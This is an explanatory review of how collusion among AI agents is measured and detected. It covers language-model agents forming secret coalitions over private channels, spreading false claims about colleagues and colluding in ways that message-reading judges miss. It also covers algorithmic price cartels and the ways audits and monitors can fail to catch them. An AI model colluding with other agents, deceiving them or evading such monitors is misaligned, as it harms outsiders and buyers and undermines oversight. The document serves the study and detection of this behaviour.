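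- In the hospital task, agents run departments such as triage and radiology and schedule patients over a week of 168 hours. Moving a patient to another hospital costs four hours. A further agent, the provisioner, distributes supplies.
- In the meeting task, each agent represents a participant and commits to times. The reward is higher when participants attend together and lower when their meetings conflict.

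The first measure is the system's loss against the cooperative optimum. If x* is the best possible list of decisions, the loss is F(x*) − F(x), usually divided by F(x*) so that tasks are comparable. A coalition is formally "Δ-collusive" if its decisions push the joint reward at least Δ below the reference result. Since an honest team of mediocre agents would also fall short of the true optimum, Nakamura and colleagues allow x* to represent the system's normal operation instead. This baseline is better for judging collusion, but it makes the verdict depend on how well the system performed in normal operation.

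The audit also calculates each agent's regret from its credited reward. Averaging regret over each group gives

regret gap = outsiders' mean regret − members' mean regret.

Nakamura and colleagues define "coalition advantage" as the outsiders' mean regret minus the members' mean regret. If the members' mean is 1 and the outsiders' is 4, the coalition advantage is 3. They take a higher value to mean a more successful coalition.

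In addition to measuring payoffs, the evaluation uses a language model to judge the agents' messages. The model gives separate ratings from 0 to 5 for whether the agents colluded, whether they tried to tamper with decisions on other channels, and whether they planned to deceive or manipulate agents elsewhere. The judge score is the average of the three ratings.

The researchers describe a compromised agent as behaving as if it were maximising (1 − λ) × the team's objective + λ × a hidden objective. At λ = 0 it pursues only the team's objective, and at λ = 1 it pursues only the coalition's. A language-model agent has no such parameter, so the researchers instead vary how strongly the prompt pushes it toward the coalition.

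The private-channel probe tests whether agents collude without being told to. The researchers pick two agents at random and give them a channel that the others cannot read. They keep the task and its prompt the same, describe the private channel in the same way as the public one, and give no hint that the pair should collude. The control is the same system with the same random seeds but no private channel. In a separate prompted condition, the researchers tell the pair that it is a secret coalition and must maximise its joint reward.

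### Results across 19 models

Nakamura and colleagues ran the probe on the ticket task with 19 models and ten seeds for each.

| | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to form a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose regret gap rose | 11 of 19 (57.89%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 (10.53%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Correlation between the two changes | −0.24 | −0.14 |

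The figure of 57.89% sounds like a finding, but it is close to what chance would give. If the channel had no effect and each model's gap were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 of 19 would rise about 32% of the time. At least 15 would rise only about 1% of the time, so the prompted result is much harder to put down to luck. (Both calculations treat the models as independent, which models from the same developer may not be.)

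The significance tests in the paper's appendix lead to the same conclusion. Averaged over the 19 models, the private channel raised the regret gap by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data are consistent with a small fall, no effect or a rise of more than 1. The judge score rose by 0.51 on average, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. This reflects small increases in many models' scores, few of which rose by a full point. Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe unprompted collusion as mainly a matter of communication.

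The rise in judge scores when a second channel is added may be partly due to how the judge's questions are worded. Two of the three questions concern attempts to influence agents on other channels or message boards, and agents with only a public channel have little opportunity to do that. In the prompted condition, a rise is very likely because the prompt tells the pair that it is a coalition, and the judge's instructions reserve high ratings for explicit coalition coordination.

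To check the judge, three people rated 36 transcripts without knowing which condition each came from. On whether agents colluded, the judge's ranking agreed with the human consensus almost as well as an individual rater's did (rank correlations of 0.63 for the judge and 0.67 for the rater). On tampering, the correlations were 0.42 for the judge and 0.66 for an individual rater. That difference was not statistically significant, but 36 transcripts are too few to show that the judge is as good as a human rater. Other large judge models produced similar overall results, while a smaller one gave lower scores.

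Nakamura and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1-mini, whose regret gap had risen sharply in the probe, with 50 seeds instead of ten. The private channel raised its gap by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. This is the study's best evidence that a private channel alone can change what agents do, but it is weak. The researchers chose this model because its first result was large, and the highest of 19 noisy results would look large even if no model had a real effect. They acknowledge this and call the finding exploratory. The test would be worth repeating on fresh seeds for all 19 models.

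The weak negative correlations mean that the regret gap did not rise noticeably more in models whose messages became more suspicious. But with 19 models, the unprompted correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.63 and 0.24, which rules out a strong positive relationship but not a modest one.

Larger models showed less unprompted collusion in their actions than smaller ones. In a comparison of six models across all the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a consistently low regret gap, whether or not the researchers prompted it to collude. Results varied more on harder tasks, so an auditor would learn less from ten seeds about a hospital than about a ticket queue.

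### Planning to collude without doing it

The messages and the regret gap can point to different conclusions. Nakamura and colleagues distinguish direct collusion, where the judge score and the regret gap are both high; attempted collusion, where the judge score is high but the actions are ineffective; and hidden collusion, where the judge score is low but the actions favour the coalition.

In an earlier, six-model version of the study, the researchers classed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini as direct colluders. The two Kimi K2 models were the clearest cases of what they call "collusion on paper". In one run, a Kimi agent wrote on the private channel that it would publicly claim the implementation job so that a rival would switch to testing, and later told its partner that the strategy was working perfectly. Such plans had little effect on the joint task because the agents often chose jobs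 that didn't serve the coalition.

To check whether the Kimi agents had simply been too late to get the good jobs, the researchers let the pair choose first. This hardly reduced its regret. Better jobs were available, but the agents did not take them. Adding instructions to deceive or manipulate the others didn't help either. The pair had a larger regret gap with a short prompt that only told it to maximise the coalition's joint reward.

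They classed Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini as hidden colluders, and reported that GPT-4.1-mini's regret gap was 18.5% above the baseline although its messages showed no apparent collusion. "Hidden collusion" may be too strong a name for this pattern. Two agents that can talk privately may avoid picking the same job, which lowers their regret without making any other agent worse off. The regret gap would then rise, just as the payoff gap does in the benign case with six agents. Calculating member gain and outsider loss separately would show whether the other agents lost anything.

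Persuasion gave mixed results. The earlier version concluded that three tactics significantly lowered the coalition's regret in most networks: presenting bad choices as helpful, claiming authority, and offering favours in return. In the later appendix's averages, however, the tactics lowered regret in only 13 of 27 combinations of model, network and tactic. In star networks, where all communication goes through one central agent, they lowered regret in seven of nine combinations. Each experiment used five seeds, so this result is tentative but worth following up.

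In the meeting task, several agents repeated the same false claim about a colleague, such as that she was away all week. As the number of liars grew, more of the other agents believed the claim, but the joint reward changed much less, so a successful lie did not necessarily damage the schedule much. Giving all agents a reliable record of the colleague's availability cut acceptance of the false claim from 8 of 40 cases to none.

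Control over shared resources mattered more than persuasion in the hospital. Coalitions that included the provisioner reliably met their objectives, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they could manipulate little besides scheduling.

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their audit assumes the auditor knows who the coalition's members are. In the six-agent example, if an auditor correctly identifies one colluder but mistakes an outsider for the other, the apparent members average 10.5 and the apparent outsiders 9.25. The measured member gain falls from 3 to 0.5 and the measured outsider loss from 2 to 0.75, although the coalition has not changed.

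They also acknowledge that the private-channel probe does not separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication, because the pair gets both. A better control would give two agents an additional channel that everyone can read, which keeps the extra communication but removes the secrecy.

One of their own experiments comes close to this. They prompted pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents to collude and had a monitor read the private channel and post reports of any coalition planning to the public board. Across 40 paired runs, the average regret gap fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The agents could still talk, so exposure seems to have removed most of their advantage. But the public reports also gave the other agents new information, and the experiment covers only agents that had been told to collude.

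### Why the regret gap can miss a cartel

The regret gap works when a coalition's plan is also the best choice for each member. Two agents who divide the easiest jobs between them have little reason to switch, so their regret is low. A price cartel is different, because each member passes up a choice that would earn it more in the short run.

In the two-seller prisoner's dilemma, for example, either seller could earn 5 by undercutting alone when both keep prices high. Customers who always buy whatever suits them best at the posted prices have zero regret whether those prices are high or low.

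| | Both undercut | Both keep prices high |
|---|---|---|
| Each seller's payoff | 1 | 3 |
| Customers' total payoff | 8 | 2 |
| Sellers' mean regret | 0 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Customers' mean regret | 0 | 0 |
| Regret gap | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

Each cartel member gains 2 and the customers lose 6 in total, yet the regret gap falls from 0 to −2. An auditor who took a high regret gap as the sign of a successful coalition would conclude that this cartel had failed.

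Even when future rewards are counted, the regret gap does not distinguish collusion from honest competition. If both sellers follow grim trigger and the discount factor is 0.9, keeping to the high price is worth 30 to each seller and undercutting is worth only 14, so neither would gain by undercutting. The regret gap is therefore 0, the same as under honest competition.

Regret can also understate harm to outsiders. Suppose a coalition in the ticket task takes all the good jobs, and an outsider settles for the best one left. To do better, the outsider would have to claim a job that another agent already holds, which causes a clash and may bring it no extra reward. Its regret can therefore be zero because the coalition has taken every better job.

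By contrast, economists who audit pricing algorithms treat low regret as evidence that a seller is not colluding, because a seller with low regret is already close to its best response to the market (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*). The paper uses a stricter version of regret, which measures how much a seller could have gained by consistently replacing each price it charged with another.

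The earlier example with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 supports this reading. At the competitive prices, both sellers' regret is about zero. At the higher prices, the lower-cost seller could earn about 0.006 more per round by cutting its price to 0.52, and the other about 0.009 more by cutting to 0.56. The buyer has no regret, so the regret gap is about −0.008 even though the buyer has lost 0.070.

Each reading of low regret suits the setting it was designed for. Low regret among members may mean that they have taken the best jobs in a team that shares out work, whereas in a market it suggests that they are competing. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of coordination is involved can't tell from regret alone whether a coalition has succeeded, and also needs the payoffs of members and outsiders.

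## Testing prices and other behaviour for collusion

An auditor of a real market usually cannot switch a coalition off and rerun the market. The auditor can still compare profits with a calculated benchmark, or interfere with one agent and watch how the others react. An auditor with no access to the agents can check whether market records are consistent with competition. Most of these methods come from research on price setting.

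### The profit index

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let Q-learning sellers compete in a simulated market and measured the result with an index:

profit index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what a seller earns in the equilibrium of a single round. Monopoly profit is what it earns when the sellers' prices maximise their joint profit. If competitive profit is 20, monopoly profit is 35 and observed profit is 32, the index is (32 − 20)/(35 − 20) = 0.8, which means the sellers earn 80% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would.

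In the main experiments, two sellers chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous round's prices. They had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and the average index ranged from 0.7 to 0.9.

If every seller belongs to the coalition and the baseline is competition, the numerator of the index is the member gain. The index's accuracy depends on the estimates of competitive and monopoly profit. If the auditor in the example puts competitive profit at 26 instead of 20, the index falls to 0.67. If the auditor keeps competitive profit at 20 but puts monopoly profit at 50 instead of 35, it falls to 0.4. Researchers who write their own simulation know both figures, but an auditor of a real market has to estimate costs and demand. Even in the simulation, the index can be about 0.12 without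 any collusion if the available price nearest to the competitive one is slightly above it.

### Forcing one agent to cut its price

A high index doesn't show why prices are high. Calvano and colleagues use the word collusion only for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing undercutting. They cite an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak in which some Q-learners had no memory and gave no weight to future rewards. These learners couldn't deter anyone, yet they restricted output even more than those that could retaliate.

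The forced-deviation test looks for punishment directly:

1. Train the agents until their policies stop changing, then switch learning off.
2. Record the prices they settle on.
3. For one period, override one agent and make it charge the price that would earn it the most in that period.
4. Return control to the agent and record both prices until they settle again.
5. Compare the overridden agent's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the price cut.

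Two players that follow Pavlov in the prisoner's dilemma show what the test looks for. The payoffs below are the same as earlier, except that a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

| Round | A's action | B's action | A's payoff | A's payoff without the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defect (forced) | cooperate | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | defect | defect | 1 | 3 |
| 3 onward | cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 |

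With a discount factor of 0.9, A gains 1 immediately and loses 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in the next round, so deviating leaves it 0.8 worse off.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the same simulated market. After the forced cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, by an average of 0.30 from about 1.78. In 1,006 pairs, both sellers then returned to their earlier prices or price cycle, on average within five periods. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

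Other simulations produce the same pattern. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds punishment in every retained run, so the pattern does not come from averaging chaotic responses. But in some of those runs, the punishment was too weak to make the price cut unprofitable. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that sellers also punish almost every deviation when they don't all change their prices at the same time.

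The test shows that a seller's price depends on what its rival does and that a simple price cut isn't profitable. A high price alone shows neither, since the seller might have high costs or might never have tried a lower price.

However, competitive sellers also lower their prices when a rival does. In this simulated market, the forced price is about 1.60, and a seller that cared only about the current round would respond with about 1.53. The rival's price fell to about 1.47 on average, which is only slightly lower. An auditor should therefore compare the rival's response with a competitive one and count only the extra price cut as punishment.

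A lasting price war after one forced price cut can also be a sign of collusion. Under grim trigger, prices never recover from such a cut, and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning sellers' policies match grim trigger.

### Could the high prices be a mistake?

A Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken. Suppose a seller tries undercutting early in training, when its rival is still choosing prices at random, and estimates that undercutting is worth 8. It later learns that the high price is worth 10. Once it stops exploring, it keeps choosing the high price and won't find out if undercutting would now be worth 12. Poor exploration then keeps prices high, even though nobody would punish a cut.

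Several studies reviewed by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso support this explanation. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted sellers priced competitively once their algorithm also updated its estimates for prices it had not charged. Hansen and colleagues found that algorithms set high prices even when they could not punish anyone.

Calvano and colleagues reply that if poor exploration were the whole explanation, prices should also stay high when punishment is impossible. In their experiments, sellers without memory priced almost competitively. Reducing the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 cut the index from over 0.8 to 0.16, although it rose slightly as the discount factor fell further. They also calculated each seller's best response to its rival's final policy. With fairly extensive exploration, both sellers played a best response in about half of the sessions, and the average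 loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. In a later paper, they distinguish "genuine" collusion from the "spurious" high prices that result when an algorithm starts with overly optimistic estimates.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a one-period price cut rarely pays, but doubt that the sellers have learned to punish. They ran further tests on the same 1,024 pairs:

- They forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 960 pairs, much as it had after an undercut.
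- They repeated the original test with randomly generated policies, which contain no learned strategy. Prices returned to their previous level in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained sellers.
- They matched each trained seller with a grim-trigger opponent that began by cooperating. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers undercut it and set off a permanent price war.
- They calculated the most profitable plan against each seller's fixed policy. On average it earned 17.5% more than the seller's partner was earning.

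The result for price rises is the weakest of these objections, because a punishment rule can respond to any departure from the agreed price. The result for random policies is a stronger objection. Two fixed policies with a one-period memory always end up repeating some sequence of prices. 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs had only one such sequence, so their prices would have returned to it after any disturbance. The return to high prices is therefore poor evidence of a strategy, although training did make the return faster and more reliable.

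Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 17.5% and the 0.2% differ because they measure different things. As they read it, the earlier calculation is for a seller that changes its price once and then returns to its old policy. In their own calculation, the seller can keep deviating and plan around the rival's reactions. When they retrained five pairs under conditions closer to the original experiment, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%.

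The evidence suggests that these sellers deter a rival that cuts prices naively but not one that plans ahead. This doesn't change the harm to buyers, but it matters for the remedy, because an operator might end the high prices just by making one seller explore more.

### Tests that need only market records

A regulator usually can't override a firm's pricing software, but it may be able to collect prices, sales or bids. A statistical test of these data starts from the null hypothesis that the firms are competing, and rejects it if competing firms would be very unlikely to produce such data.

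*Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2020) tests whether two sellers' prices fit a competitive equilibrium. The null hypothesis is that prices are close to the single-round equilibrium and that the gaps between prices and that equilibrium follow a known type of distribution, such as one with many small gaps and few large ones. To run the test, a regulator needs both sellers' prices over time and a record of outside shocks to demand. The regulator chooses a general form for the demand function, finds the version that brings the observed prices closest to equilibrium, and checks whether the remaining gaps have the expected distribution.

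In simulations with 10 to 500 observations, the test never rejected the hypothesis of competition when the sellers were competing. When they were colluding, it rejected that hypothesis at every sample size from 20 upward, but not at 10. There was only one simulation for each sample size, so these results don't establish how often the test makes mistakes.

The test can also miss collusion because it estimates the average gap from the same data and then checks only the shape of the distribution. The simulated competitors' gaps averaged about 0.05, while the colluders' fitted gaps averaged about 8 in the sample of ten that the test missed. A regulator who knew what size of gap was normal would have noticed the difference immediately, and could add a check on the average. Honest sellers can fail the test if they price badly or if the demand function is poorly chosen, and Hespanhol and Aswani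 stress that rejecting competition is not proof of collusion.

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding between Competition and Collusion*, test bids for highway maintenance contracts. Their null hypothesis is that each firm bids independently, given what everyone knows about the firms' costs. A regulator can check two consequences of this hypothesis. First, the unexplained parts of two firms' bids should be uncorrelated after accounting for known influences on cost, such as a firm's distance from the site and its spare capacity. Second, a firm should respond in the same way to any two rivals with the same costs. If it bids aggressively against one nearby rival but not another, it may be colluding with the second.

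Suppose firm A's bids in four auctions differ from their predicted values by +3, −2, +4 and −5, and firm B's by +2, −3, +5 and −4. The correlation is 0.96. Four auctions are too few to prove anything, but the same correlation over a hundred would need explaining. The regulator needs losing bids as well as winning ones, and good data on each firm's costs. A shared cost that the regulator can't observe, such as a common supplier's price, would produce the same correlation. Two firms using the same bidding model could also produce it, so this problem is more serious with AI bidders. A cartel can also pass both checks if every member adds 10% to its competitive bid.

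Hespanhol and Aswani object that tests based on exact equilibrium raise too many false alarms, because real bidders make mistakes and no model describes their behaviour perfectly.

The regret audits of Hartline, Long and Zhang examine one seller at a time. A seller counts as non-collusive if its regret is low for at least one plausible value of its costs. The regulator needs data on the seller's prices and sales, and the prices must vary enough to estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. A seller that never varies its price may lack the data to pass, so it may have to try other prices occasionally to show that it is competing.

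Uncertainty about costs is a serious weakness. Suppose a seller that charges p sells 20 − 2p units at its rivals' current prices. It charges 8 and sells 4.

| Seller's cost per unit | Profit at a price of 8 | Best price | Profit at the best price | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 6 | 32 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

If the true cost is 2 but the regulator considers 6 plausible, the seller passes the test. A regulator with access to the seller's accounts could narrow the range of plausible costs.

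| Test | Null hypothesis | Data needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium fit | Prices are near a one-round equilibrium, with gaps of a known type | Prices of all sellers and demand shocks | Misses collusion in small samples or when the gaps have the expected shape; rejects honest sellers if the demand model is wrong |
| Bid tests | Firms bid independently, given known costs | All bids and each firm's cost conditions | Hidden shared costs look like collusion; a uniform markup passes |
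| Regret audit | The seller has low regret at some plausible cost | One seller's prices, sales and cost range | A wide cost range lets colluders pass; honest sellers may lack enough price variation |

### Which learners can collude

Whether low regret rules out collusion depends on the kind of regret. External regret compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned by choosing one fixed action throughout. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and in each round the cheaper one sells one unit, or each sells half a unit if their prices are equal. Over eight rounds, both charge 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 8, so each earns 10. If both had always charged 1, each would have earned only 4.

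No fixed price would have earned either seller more than 10, so neither has external regret. For example, always charging 7 would have won only the last round and earned 7. But if a seller had replaced only its price of 8 with 7, it would have earned 7 in that round instead of 4. Internal regret counts this missed gain because it compares an agent's choices with such targeted replacements. A regret audit therefore needs the stricter version of regret that Hartline and colleagues use.

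Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that the problem also arises in a more realistic market, where two agents that minimise external regret can reach arbitrarily high prices. The market is like Calvano and colleagues', except that buyers cannot choose to buy nothing.

They also identify a broad class of agents that can't collude in this type of market. An action is empirically dominated if some other action would have earned more in almost every round so far. A domination-avoiding agent learns to almost never use such actions. When all the agents in a game are domination-avoiding, they gradually stop playing every action that repeated elimination of dominated actions would remove. In the pricing game, each agent first abandons prices that earn less than some other price no matter what its rival charges. Once both agents have abandoned those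 prices, more prices become dominated, and the process repeats until the only prices left are within two grid steps of the competitive price.

The class includes all agents that minimise internal regret and several standard algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, which shifts probability toward actions that have performed well. These agents still can't collude when given a limited memory of past prices. Nisan and Zerah therefore attribute Q-learners' collusion to foresight, because a Q-learner may accept less profit now to avoid a price war later, which a domination-avoiding agent can't do. This explanation assumes that Q-learners understand retaliation better than the experiments of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso support, though both teams agree that Q-learners can sustain high prices.

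The self-play theorem of Bertrand and colleagues concerns Q-learners with foresight. They extend it to agents that keep exploring, provided exploration is rare enough. The only symmetric policies with a one-round memory that are stable under this learning process are always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov. Tit-for-tat is not stable, despite its prominence in research on cooperation. Because always defect is also stable, a regulator can't tell whether two firms will collude just from knowing that they use Q-learning.

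These theorems would be most useful for approving software before its release. A regulator could require algorithms that provably avoid dominated actions, but this would also exclude agents that sacrifice profit now for legitimate long-term reasons. No comparable guarantee exists for language models.

### Pricing agents built on language models

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2025) found that language-model agents also charged prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the prompt affected how high prices rose. The paper traced the high prices partly to the agents trying to avoid price wars.

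In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether such collusion survives when the sellers differ. They used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in a market with Calvano and colleagues' demand function and costs, and did ten runs per condition. Prompts gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents a discount factor of 0. Each run ended after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if all prices stayed within 5% of the lowest for 100 consecutive rounds.

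| Sellers | Average price | Rise above the competitive price of 1.47 | Average rounds until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, only one with its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
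| One patient, one fixed Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% | 1,000 |
| One patient, one Q-learner still learning | 1.58 | 8% | 1,000 |

The patient pairs took about 195 rounds, while Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed about 850,000 periods to settle at typical settings. Even if the Q-learners changed prices every minute, that would take more than a year and a half. Slow learning is one of the main reasons to doubt that Q-learners would collude in practice, but it is much less of an obstacle for language models.

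A simple model explains why patience and information matter. If a rival detects undercutting with probability ρ and then punishes it forever, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least

(D − C) ÷ (D − C + ρ(C − N))

where D is the profit from undercutting, C the profit from colluding and N the profit from competing. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the minimum rises from 0.5 to about 0.67 if the rival notices undercutting only half the time. An agent that can't see its rival's prices is a weak threat, and a short-sighted agent has no reason to care about the threat at all.

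The difference in model size did not reduce collusion much. The larger model set a steady price and the smaller one gradually followed it. The results with Q-learners are harder to interpret. Keppo and colleagues conclude that mixing types of algorithm prevents sustained collusion, but they had trained each Q-learner with another Q-learner, so the language model was both a different kind of agent and an unfamiliar partner. Q-learners also price much lower with other Q-learners they had not trained with. The two Q-learner rows also report the lowest price in the final round, which understates the average.

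Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers and concluded that five sellers fail to sustain collusion. They compared every group with the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The last two columns below show the comparison recalculated from their demand function.

| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise above 1.47 | Competitive price for that many sellers | Rise above that price |
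|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Collusion still weakens with four or five sellers, but much less than the reported figures suggest. Three sellers charged the full monopoly price for a three-seller market. Five sellers stayed about 15% above the competitive level, even though this figure is again based on the lowest final price. The five sellers never met the convergence rule, but that rule only measures whether prices are close together. Two short-sighted agents met it at the competitive price, and each additional seller makes it harder to meet.

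Keppo and colleagues repeated some conditions with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, 57% above the competitive price and well above the monopoly price of about 1.92. The table below gives the outcomes implied by the demand function if both sellers charge the average price. The buyers' figure is the expected gain per potential customer.

| | Competition | DeepSeek-R1 pair | GPT-5-mini pair |
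|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| Profit per seller | 0.223 | 0.327 | 0.239 |
| Profit index | 0 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| Buyers' expected gain | 0.715 | 0.423 | 0.113 |

The GPT-5-mini sellers price so high that they lose most of the extra profit, so their profit index is almost at the competitive level. The high prices also make their buyers lose about twice as much as the DeepSeek pair's buyers. An auditor who reports the index without the buyers' losses would therefore wrongly rank the DeepSeek pair as more harmful.

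The competitive benchmark is also less reliable for GPT-5-mini. Two short-sighted agents charged only 1.05, barely above the cost of 1 and far below the equilibrium price of 1.47. The patient pair's price was 121% above the short-sighted pair's price, but only 57% above the equilibrium price. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion brought the patient pair's price down to 1.04.

These experiments measure prices without forcing any agent to deviate, so they can't establish whether the agents punish undercutting. The agents often mention price wars in their written reasoning, but Keppo and colleagues caution that such explanations don't show how a model reached its decision. Researchers could easily extend the same experiments by forcing one language-model seller to cut its price and another to raise it.

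## Finding out which agents form the coalition

A test on prices or profits can show that a market looks suspicious without showing which agents are responsible. Unless someone has named the members, an auditor has to search a very large number of possible coalitions.

### The size of the search

A population of 12 agents contains 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2) and 4,083 possible coalitions of two or more (2¹² = 4,096 sets, minus the empty set and the 12 single agents).

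Suppose nobody is colluding and the auditor tests all 66 pairs at the 5% level, so each test has a 5% chance of flagging an innocent pair. The auditor should expect 66 × 0.05 = 3.3 false pairs, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 97%. Testing all 4,083 possible coalitions would flag about 204 by chance. The 1,200 or so agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident make 719,400 pairs, so testing every pair would flag about 36,000 by chance.

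The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 66 pairs, the auditor flags a pair only if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the pair is innocent, is below 0.05/66, or about 0.00076. This keeps the chance of flagging any innocent pair at 5% or less, but it can miss real coalition members. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at or below its threshold of k × 0.05/66, where k is its position in the list, and flags that pair and every pair before it. This limits the expected share of innocent pairs among those flagged.

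| Rank | Pair | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 0.0002 | 0.00076 | 0.00076 |
| 2 | A and C | 0.0012 | 0.00076 | 0.00152 |
| 3 | B and C | 0.0021 | 0.00076 | 0.00227 |
| 4 | D and K | 0.0200 | 0.00076 | 0.00303 |

With these invented p-values, Bonferroni flags only A and B. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the top three pairs, which together suggest a coalition of A, B and C. But its guarantee requires tests that are independent or related in certain ways, and tests of pairs that share an agent may not qualify. An auditor with access to populations known to be honest can avoid this problem by recording the highest pair score in each one. The auditor then flags a pair in the audited population only if its score beats 95% of those maximums.

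The simplest remedy is to split the data. The auditor searches the first half freely, writes down one suspected coalition, and tests only that coalition on the second half.

When an auditor corrects for testing many coalitions, the amount of data needed grows much more slowly than the number of coalitions. Consider a standard one-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size. With 12 agents, applying a Bonferroni correction across all 66 pairs requires about 2.6 times as much data as testing a single coalition named in advance. Correcting across all 4,083 coalitions of two or more agents requires about 4.1 times as much. Computation is a harder limit, because 40 agents can form more than a trillion coalitions. Practical methods therefore use some clue to find candidates without listing every coalition.

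### Whose actions help whom

Kerr and Cohen (2012), in *Detecting and Identifying Coalitions*, use the clue that members tend to favour the same agents, namely each other. Their method needs a record of who helped or harmed whom, but no knowledge of the coalition's plan:

1. Describe each agent by a list of numbers, one for every agent in the population, showing how much net benefit it has given that agent. The list places the agent at a point in what Kerr and Cohen call benefit space.
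2. Divide the points into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre and then moves each centre to the average of its points.
3. For each cluster, calculate the average benefit that one member gives another.
4. Calculate the same average for many random groups of the same size. If the cluster's average would be very unlikely for a random group, label all its agents as coalition members.

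Suppose a cluster of four agents has an average of 5, while random groups of four average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The cluster is five standard deviations above the average for random groups, which would happen by chance less than once in a million draws.

Kerr and Cohen tested the method in a simulated marketplace of 1,000 agents who rated each other. Some coalitions posted false bad reviews of competitors, and others posted false good reviews of their own members. When one coalition posted false bad reviews, the method never accused an innocent agent, though it missed some members of the smallest coalitions. It did slightly worse with false good reviews. In 120 trials with no coalition, it wrongly labelled three agents out of 120,000. Kerr and Cohen also warn that overall accuracy can mislead when colluders are rare, because a detector that never accuses anyone is 99% accurate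 if ten of 1,000 agents collude.

Distances in benefit space help to explain why small coalitions are hard to find. Suppose each member gives every other member a benefit of b and nobody else gives anything. An agent can't review itself, so two members' lists of benefits given differ in two places, and their points are √2 × b apart. A member of a coalition of size m is √(m − 1) × b from an agent that helps nobody. Two partners are therefore further from each other than from an outsider, and members are closer to each other than to outsiders only when the coalition has at least four members. This problem doesn't arise with agents who attack the same competitors, because their lists can be identical.

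Step 4 removes agents who may cluster because they have similar tastes and buy from the same sellers, but who don't benefit each other. It does not remove honest neighbours who often trade with each other and leave good reviews, so they would look like a coalition. An auditor runs step 4 once per cluster, and so needs to correct for the number of clusters. Kerr's doctoral thesis, *Addressing the Issues of Coalitions and Collusion in Multiagent Systems*, notes that coalitions may be benign or even desirable, so a detected coalition needs a separate check for harm.

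### Scoring each player's effect on the others

Poker players can collude without breaking any rule of the game. For example, a player might raise whenever its partner raises, whatever its own cards, to make everyone else fold. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) looks for the effect of such play on winnings rather than for particular tricks.

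They start with a value function, which estimates how much each player can expect to win from any point in a hand if everyone follows a reference strategy from then on. Each action changes these estimates, and the method credits the change to the player who acted. If B expects to win 2 before A raises and 5 afterwards, A's action was worth +3 to B. Changes caused by the cards go to chance. Adding up the changes gives a collusion table, such as this one for a single hand. (The published version gives C's effect on A as +2, but its totals and scores require +1.)

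| Effect on | From A's actions | From B's actions | From C's actions | From chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

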